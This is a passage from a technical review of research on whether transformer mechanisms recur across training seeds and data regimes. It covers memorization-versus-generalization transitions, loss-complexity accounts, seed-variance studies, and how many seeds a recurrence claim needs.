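Carroll and colleagues also consider the trade-off between loss and complexity, but they measure complexity from the weights. They use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. Their measure, the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, is roughly the number of parameters that a solution effectively uses. It is low if the weights can move away from the solution in many directions without raising the loss.

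For a Bayesian learner that has seen $n$ samples, the log-odds of the region of weights around the memorizing solution, compared with the region around the generalizing one, are approximately

$$n\,\Delta L - (\lambda_M - \lambda_G)\log n.$$

This resembles the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues, but the penalty grows slowly and the loss term grows in direct proportion to the data, which affects when the switch occurs. With a loss gap of 0.001 and a complexity gap of 5, the favored algorithm changes at about 54,500 samples. Halving the loss gap delays the change to about 117,000 samples, a little more than twice as late instead of four times. However, Carroll and colleagues use the formula only for qualitative predictions, since gradient descent is not Bayesian inference and a training step need not count as one sample.

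With few tasks, they expect a network to go straight to dMMSE, which is both simpler and more accurate than ridge regression. With an intermediate number, dMMSE is more accurate but more complex, so the network should approach ridge regression before moving to dMMSE. With many tasks, the loss gap between the two is so small that the network should not leave ridge regression during the run.

The two-layer networks in Carroll and colleagues' regression experiment followed these patterns. With 16 to 128 training tasks, error on new tasks fell toward that of ridge regression and then rose to that of dMMSE. The paper calls this the *transient ridge* phenomenon. Error began to rise after about 2,600 steps with 16 tasks and 14,700 with 128. Above the threshold, networks approached ridge regression and stayed near it.

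The learning coefficient, unlike file size, reflects what a transformer has learned. To estimate it, the researchers sampled weights near the trained ones and measured how much the loss rose on average. The coefficient of the memorizing networks increased with the number of tasks and passed that of ridge regression at about the number where transience began, as the theory requires.

Some of the evidence fits this explanation less well. The estimated coefficient stopped rising above 32 tasks, although a solution that stores more tasks should be more complex. The researchers suspect that the networks were only approximating dMMSE by then. During training, the coefficient jumped near the turning point for some intermediate numbers of tasks, as expected if the network had moved to a more complex solution. For somewhat larger numbers, the jump was faint or missing. All the networks had the same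 seed and initial weights, so the results do not show how much these estimates vary between runs.

The theory also predicts that dMMSE should win for any finite number of tasks, given enough data, and Carroll and colleagues could not explain why their networks stayed with ridge regression:

- **Capacity.** Smaller networks had slightly lower thresholds, which points to a limit on storage. But 256 tasks amount to only 2,048 numbers, far fewer than the main network has parameters. If capacity is the limit, the difficulty is probably in using the stored tasks.
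- **Too little training.** The turning point comes later as tasks are added, but near the threshold it was still far from the end of the run.
- **Loss of flexibility.** In similar networks, many weights shrink to nearly zero late in training, which could make further changes difficult.

### Three tests of the accounts

Experiments with several seeds, different model widths and altered learning speeds offer ways to separate the accounts, which make different predictions in their simplest forms:

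| Account | Seeds near the threshold | Wider MLP | Slower learning of the generalizing circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss against complexity | All show a similar blend | More memorizing if the penalty falls | No change |
| Race between circuits | Two separate groups | More memorizing if storage gets faster | Higher threshold |
| Geometry of the loss | Two groups are possible | Depends on the learning coefficients | No change |

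The split between seeds favors the race explanation. Nguyen and Reddy derived this split from their theory, and Gibson and colleagues found a similar one in the Markov chain experiments. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues has no term for the seed. Near $\eta = 0$ it predicts that every network is a mixture, whereas most of the observed networks had learned one algorithm or the other. The formula's close fit is not decisive, because each setup had only one network for each number of tasks. Training networks with many different seeds on Wurgaft and colleagues' classification task, which they adapted from Nguyen and Reddy's, would be a direct test.

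The geometric account can more easily explain a split between seeds. Its odds compare regions of weights, and a network can be in only one region at a time, so different seeds could end in different regions even when the odds are equal. But the two networks that Carroll and colleagues trained near the threshold ended between the two predictors, with their loss still falling slowly. Both were single-seed runs, so they can't show whether networks trained from other seeds would have separated into groups.

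Model width is a poor test because every account can explain why a wider network memorizes more. Wurgaft and colleagues found that widening the MLP led to more memorizing and that the fitted $\beta$ fell exponentially with width. They interpret this as a weaker penalty on complexity in larger models. But they fitted $\beta$ separately at each width, so the formula describes the effect rather than predicting it. The effect might also arise because a wider MLP memorizes faster, which would help memorizing win a race between the algorithms, or because it has room for more tasks.

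Which part of the network gets wider also matters. When Park and colleagues widened the whole transformer and kept the number of training steps the same, generalizing seemed to get easier. That could happen if extra width also helps the attention circuit. To make width a more useful test, researchers could measure how fast MLPs of different widths memorize on their own and use those speeds to predict the threshold, as Nguyen and Reddy did for context length.

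Experiments that change learning speed provide the clearest evidence. In the Markov chain experiments, Gibson and colleagues slowed learning in only the generalizing circuit, and the first threshold rose. Neither the file-size penalty nor a solution's learning coefficient explains this increase.

Nguyen and Reddy changed a seemingly minor feature of the data, the balance of labels in each context. In their ordinary sequences, the numbers of positive and negative labels varied by chance, so the more common label was slightly more likely to be correct. According to their theory, this weak signal pushes the attention circuit in the right direction early in training. When they gave every context exactly 50 labels of each kind, many more seeds failed to learn copying and the threshold rose sharply. Copying and memorizing remained equally accurate and needed the same code as before, so this result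 too is hard to explain without following how training reaches a solution.

Defenders of a complexity penalty could reply that the prior includes the whole training procedure. Wurgaft and colleagues allow the prior to depend on the learner and the architecture, so a circuit that the model learns slowly could count as more complex. This reply keeps the formula, but the penalty would then include anything that makes a solution hard to reach, and we could no longer estimate it by compressing a file.

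### Where the accounts are compatible

The race best explains whether a generalizing circuit forms early in training, and the loss gap best explains why a network that has generalized later memorizes. Both explanations can be true of the same network, and Gibson and colleagues combine them, adding a storage limit above which memorizing is no longer advantageous. Wurgaft and colleagues regard their formula as explaining what drives the competition between circuits and leave open how training carries it out. Reddy is an author of all three papers, and their explanations need not be treated as opposing positions.

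The accounts of transience apply to different tasks. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the copying circuit disappears only with an extra penalty on attention weights. In regression, where dMMSE has the lower loss, Carroll and colleagues saw transience without weight decay or other explicit regularization, so such a penalty cannot be its general cause. The gating theory from *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* also relies on a difference in error, without a complexity penalty.

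The accounts do conflict over unlimited training. If a network can represent the memorizing predictor, both loss-complexity formulas imply that it will eventually memorize any finite set of tasks for which $\Delta L$ is above zero. A true threshold can then exist only if capacity is limited or training stops improving the network. Longer runs alone cannot show which of these is responsible. A more informative test would take a network that has stopped short of memorizing and increase only its storage capacity. If it then memorized, capacity had probably been the limit.

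Turnbull and Simon explain transience without a competing circuit. They derive it from the kernel and the task statistics rather than by fitting a curve to the training runs. In one example, theory and experiment agreed up to 50,000 samples, but the predicted curves continue to a trillion, so much of the predicted path to memorization is untested.

In both Turnbull and Simon's account and the loss-complexity formulas, simple solutions come first. Turnbull and Simon define a simple function as a polynomial of low degree, whereas the formulas measure simplicity by file size. Their experiment with equal numbers of tasks challenges the file-size measure, because removing kurtosis delayed memorizing even though the network still had 256 tasks to store. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues could explain the delay if removing kurtosis also narrowed the loss gap, which one can calculate from the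 two ideal predictors.

The kernel account does not explain why transformers trained on the same tasks with different random seeds divide into two groups. Kernel regression with a fixed kernel gives one solution for a given dataset, whatever the network's initial weights. It can still explain why the average learning curve on new tasks first improves and then gets worse.

Grokking is harder to explain with either loss-complexity formula because the change goes the other way, from memorizing to generalizing. Carroll and colleagues note that their main trade-off does not cover changes that reduce complexity, although smaller terms in the theory might. Under Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, if two solutions fit the training data equally well, the simpler one should lead from the start. Varma and colleagues' weight-norm account avoids this problem because it also requires the general circuit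 to be slower to learn.

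## Does a mechanism recur only within one regime?

Whichever explanation of the switch is right, the algorithm a transformer learns depends on more than its training data. So when researchers find the same mechanism in every network they train, they still have to work out how much of the agreement comes from training them all the same way.

### Recurrence as a probability

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a particular model by its architecture, initial weights and training data. If we add the optimizer and the training time, and let the seed choose the initial weights and the order of the data, recurrence becomes a conditional probability:

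$$r_A(D, M, O, t) = \Pr(\text{a run learns algorithm } A \mid D, M, O, t).$$

Here $D$ is the training data, $M$ is the architecture, $O$ is the optimizer with its settings, and $t$ is the training time. Only the seed is random. In the baseline sorting experiment, $r_A$ is about 0.74 for the single-stage algorithm and 0.26 for the two-stage one.

A mechanism recurs in a setting if $r_A$ is close to 1 there. It recurs only within one regime if $r_A$ stays close to 1 throughout that regime and drops outside it. This does not hold if networks inside the regime learn different algorithms, or if the same mechanism appears far outside it.

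The value of $r_A$ also depends on the test for $A$, including any threshold the researchers choose. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models that had the GPT-2 small architecture and differed only in seed. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The researchers replaced the outputs of a few attention heads with those from a different prompt and counted how often the answer changed to match that prompt. They defined the circuit's size as the smallest number of heads for which this success rate passed a threshold. At one threshold, the circuit had exactly two heads in all five models. At a stricter threshold of 95%, it had two heads in some models and three in others.

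He and colleagues also trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence had contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 90%, the circuit had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may still have learned the same algorithm, since a network can spread one computation over more units.

### How a regime can make the claim trivial

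If we defined a regime by what its networks learn, the claim that a mechanism recurs only within one regime would be true by definition. Nobody does this openly, but there are less obvious ways to make the claim circular.

The claim that a mechanism recurs only within one regime is circular if the mechanism defines the regime's boundary. Gibson and colleagues locate the first Markov chain threshold by checking whether a measure of induction-head attention rises above 0.45 during training, so saying that networks form induction heads above the threshold only restates the measurement. In one plot, they also shift the curves of 16 seeds so that each crosses the threshold at the same point, which hides how much the threshold varies between seeds.

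A researcher can also narrow the regime whenever an exception turns up. If one network in a batch learns a different mechanism, its data, learning rate or initial weights will differ in some way from the others', so the researcher can always redefine the regime to exclude it.

To avoid both problems, researchers can define the regime by properties they can measure before training, then test that definition on new networks. Two such properties are the number of Markov chains and the max-sum ratio in the copying task. A theory that predicts the regime's boundary from separate measurements, as Nguyen and Reddy's did for context length, is better still. The definition must also name the architecture and the training budget.

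### Hundreds of seeds on addition and counting

The experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* come closest to measuring $r_A$, with up to 250 seeds per setting. In one experiment, the researchers trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each of many widths and depths, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The digits were in reverse order, with markers to show which ones line up.

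The smallest networks all failed on the longer numbers. Once networks had at least three layers, or a width of two heads, some runs succeeded and others failed, and the scores formed two clusters. As networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures. Someone who trained one network per size could therefore see either a sudden breakthrough or a smooth improvement, depending on the seed.

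The runs still formed two clusters when the researchers recorded the highest loss on any single token in each answer, instead of counting only fully correct answers. This loss changes smoothly as a network improves, which suggests that the clusters weren't an artifact of the all-or-nothing scoring.

A second task was to count from one number to another. Networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and then had to produce 60, with 250 seeds per size. One-layer networks were nearly perfect at length 30, but every seed failed at length 60, whatever the width. A team that trained only one-layer networks might have concluded from this consistency that transformers can't learn to count further than they were trained to. Among the largest networks, the cluster of failures disappeared. Over part of the range between these sizes, widening the network lowered the average score because fewer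 runs succeeded, although the successful runs kept getting better.

In both tasks, the size of the network varied but the kind of data did not, so the results are evidence about the role of architecture within one regime. They also measure only success, and two successful networks may have learned different algorithms.

### Eighty seeds on grammar

The same paper varies the data in the question-formation task, where Qin and colleagues had found that 50 seeds split between two rules. It trains 80 seeds per setting for 600,000 steps each to predict every word. When 10% of the relevant sentences favored the hierarchical rule, average accuracy on the out-of-distribution test jumped from near 0% to about 80%. That average combines some seeds that scored 0% with others that scored between 80 and 100%.

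Some seeds still followed the linear rule even when all of these sentences favored the hierarchical one. The researchers suggest that the sentences may have been too similar, which would fit Qin and colleagues' finding that networks need a variety of sentence structures.

The split also depended on depth. When 90% of sentences favored the hierarchical rule, the scores of six-layer networks formed two clusters, while those of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%. The three-layer networks had more similar scores, but few of them applied either rule consistently, so similar scores across seeds are not enough to show that an algorithm recurs.

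### A language model with new upper parts

Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it by partly resetting Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion parameters. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They repeated this with 80 different resets for each mixture.

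| Share of multiple-choice data | Result across 80 resets |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most score near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All score around 25% or more |

Random guessing among four answers gives 25%, so a score near 0% means the model did not produce valid answers. The clusters mostly separate models that had relearned the answer format from those that had not. The models that scored above 25% had also recovered some of their knowledge.

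Across the 80 runs, the training loss formed one smooth cluster, but the loss on the MMLU questions was clearly split at a 10% share (a statistical test rejected a single cluster, $p < 0.001$). The boundary also moved with model size. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B split at lower shares, and at 10% it scored around 25% or more in every run.

Experiments like this one, which vary a language model's data and count seeds at each setting, are rare. Five runs at 5% would probably have agreed almost perfectly, and so would five at 25%, but on the opposite outcome. The 80 runs share nearly all of their pretrained weights and began differently only in the reset parts, so they are not independent networks. Models trained from scratch might vary more, because their lower layers could differ too, or less, because their upper layers would not have been erased partway through. Learning an answer format is also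 a small change compared with switching from memorizing to generalizing.

### Language models trained on the same text

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared four small language models trained with different seeds from the start. The models were transformers with two layers, no MLPs and 3 million parameters. For each of the 16 attention heads, they measured how small changes to the head's weights affect the prediction of particular tokens. They then mapped the tokens, placing those with similar patterns across the heads close together.

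The four maps look much alike, with word endings, numbers and repeated phrases in similar places, but the heads behind them differ. Two of the networks have two induction heads in the second layer, and the other two have only one. All four maps also have a "fin" made of spaces that follow other spaces. In two networks, these tokens split off from the rest during training and later rejoined them, and in the other two they did not.

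Wang and colleagues conclude that the overall organization is partly a universal result of the architecture and the data. This is plausible, but they compared the maps mainly by eye. In the network they studied most closely, about 95% of the variation lies along a single axis on which all heads respond in the same direction. Much of the similarity between the maps could therefore reflect which tokens are generally easy or hard to predict, and have little to do with the circuits.

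Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for attention heads that help interpret ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", for example, the first word shows that the lamb is meat. They tracked attention from "lamb" to "marinated" in nine seeds of Pythia-14M. In every seed, this attention changed most between training steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most strongly to "marinated" was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

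It is unclear whether this counts as one mechanism or two. The researchers ablated such heads only in the main version of the model, where doing so clearly impaired its handling of ambiguous words. One of the two main heads there attended mostly to the preceding token, such as "of" in "friendly sort of lamb". The operation that recurs across seeds may therefore be simpler than working out a word's meaning.

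Trott studied that simpler operation, attention to the previous token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. It appeared at around step 1,000 in every model. The curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. The heads' positions were much less consistent. Like most of these comparisons, this one measured what the heads attend to and did not test what they contribute to the output.

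The largest set of models comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which has ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The runs used the same documents but different initial weights and batches. Accuracy was consistent within each size, except for two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss spiked and performance dropped. Probes for grammar and meaning also gave similar results across seeds.

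Seeds agreed much less on answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it settled at about 0.5. On four-choice questions with every answer equally common, chance agreement is 25%, so a kappa of 0.5 means two seeds give the same answer 62.5% of the time. These small models often guess, so different answers do not imply different mechanisms, and the study did not trace circuits.

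All of these models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of English documents, so we can't tell from the results whether a mechanism recurs on any text or only on text like the Pile. He and colleagues also included the original GPT-2 small, which had a different training recipe and needed three heads where the other five models needed two. Because they tested only one network with that recipe, the difference could come from the recipe or from the seed.

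Most of the evidence that spans different datasets concerns representations. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) collects reports of similar representations in networks with different initial weights, widths and architectures, and even in vision and language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) adds that features in two networks may match only after a rotation of the internal coordinates, which would explain why direct comparisons of weights show so little in common between seeds. However, the networks in the regression and grammar experiments shared their inputs and much of what they needed to represent, and they still computed different things from them.

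### How many seeds are enough

Suppose 10% of runs learn a different algorithm. The chance that five seeds all learn the common one is $0.9^5$, or 59%, so most five-seed studies would miss the exception. If the exceptions make up a share $q$ of all runs, the number of seeds needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}.$$

| Runs that learn another algorithm | Chance that five seeds all learn the common one | Seeds needed for a 95% chance of an exception |
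|---|---|---|
| 26% | 22% | 10 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

If $n$ seeds all agree, we can rule out with 95% confidence only exception rates above $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$. This threshold is 53% for four seeds, 28% for nine and 4% for 80. Agreement among the four networks in the *Embryology* study is therefore compatible with a mechanism that appears in only half of all runs. Similarly, anyone who had picked three of the ten largest *PolyPythias* models at random would have had a 47% chance of missing both unstable runs.

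These figures hold only if the runs are independent. Networks that start from the same weights, as in the regression loss-barrier test, provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs.

Running more seeds at one setting also can't locate a boundary between regimes. In the Qwen experiment, nine runs at 5% would probably have suggested that the model never learns the format, while three runs each at 5%, 10% and 25% would very likely have shown that the outcome depends on the data. Running a few seeds at many settings, with extra seeds where the first few disagree, is usually a better way to test whether a mechanism is tied to a regime than running many seeds at one setting.

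### Agreement far from a threshold

The best support for the claim that a mechanism recurs only within one regime comes from experiments that vary the data and find that training runs agree with each other on each side of a boundary. The Markov chain networks formed induction heads with many chains but not with few. Near the threshold, 64 seeds split between the two outcomes. The Qwen runs followed the same pattern. In the sorting experiment, widening the range of numbers changed which algorithm most seeds learned.

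These reversals and the agreement between seeds far from the boundary both fit a probability of learning a given mechanism that stays near 0 or 1 over wide ranges of data and changes quickly in between. The reversals should not occur if mechanisms were universal in the broad sense of 2020, with the same circuits forming whatever the data, nor should seeds agree far from the boundary if the seed alone decided which mechanism forms.

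### Variety inside one setting

However, transformers trained within one regime may not learn the same mechanism. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million parameters on documents that assign an item the same value several times and later update it once. The network has to give the current value, and it can do this correctly on every training document by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest one.

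To tell the rules apart, the researchers edited test documents so that the old value became the rare one, without changing the correct answer. They measured the share of documents on which the edit moved the network toward the old value, as the rarity rule implies. They used 25 data settings with three seeds each, and all 75 networks were at least 99.9% accurate. In 13 of the settings, this share differed by more than 0.3 between seeds. In the most extreme case, the shares for the three seeds were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98.

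The timing was much more consistent. All the networks began with a shortcut that copies the value at a fixed distance from the end, and they stopped using it sooner when old values were repeated more often. Liao and Liang conclude that the data determine when a mechanism appears, but not which one appears if several satisfy the training objective equally well.

Their own results suggest this is too strong. Averaged over seeds and settings, the share rose from 0.48 with three repeats of the old value to 0.96 with twelve, so the data did shift the odds. In the copying task, too, the variety of filler lengths largely settled a tie between two rules. The seed can matter in such a tie even though the data still have influence. Some of the variation may also come from networks that had not settled, because the measure sometimes swung widely within a single run.

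The near-perfect accuracy also excludes the settings with only two repeats. Liao and Liang left these out because the circuit that looks up values failed to form in four of the five. They report this openly, but the outcome of training still partly determined which settings they analyzed. Anyone claiming that such a circuit recurs would have to count those failures.

### Parts that outlast the algorithm

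Some parts of a mechanism recur in more than one regime. In the image experiments, the second-layer heads stayed in use when the network changed strategy. In the Markov chain networks, both pair-based algorithms begin with attention to the previous state. Gibson and colleagues also found that swapping task vectors worked in the 1-Mem circuit much as it did in 2-Mem, so the two circuits share this component even though they identify chains differently.

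Trott suggests that some parts are likely to be widespread because following repeated tokens and looking one token back are simple operations that help with almost any text. Even these depend on the data to some extent, since Aoyama and colleagues found no induction heads in networks trained on web text with very short contexts.

Conversely, the same algorithm can run on different circuits. The task recognition head can make the same predictions as an induction head, and the clock and the pizza give the same sums. These cases count as recurrence if the claim is about predictions, but as exceptions if it is about circuits.

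### What a claim of recurrence should report

The answer depends on the level of description, so anyone claiming that a mechanism recurs should first specify in what sense the mechanisms are the same. Trott lists five ways two circuits can match: what they do, where they are in the network, when they appear in training, how they connect to other parts, and which region of weight or activation space they occupy. He regards a match in function as the minimum and the others as additional evidence. The Pythia studies found close agreement in timing, which is a weaker result than agreement in function.

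The claim should then specify the properties of the data, the architecture, the optimizer and the training time, with the range over which the researchers varied each. It should state how many seeds they trained, how many of the resulting networks had the mechanism, what the others did instead and whether any runs shared weights. It should also describe the test and its cutoff, which the researchers should have chosen before looking at the results, and any settings or runs they left out.

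The baseline sorting result comes close to this standard. Gatmiry and colleagues report the architecture, the scale of the initial weights, the number of seeds, the ablation used as the test and the share of networks that learned each algorithm. Their claim is narrower than "transformers sort in one stage", but another team can check it, then vary one setting and see whether the shares change.

For most large language models, nobody outside the developer can supply these details, because only one training run is public. A finding from such a model is evidence that the mechanism can occur. Finding out how often it would recur on the same or different data requires training more networks.
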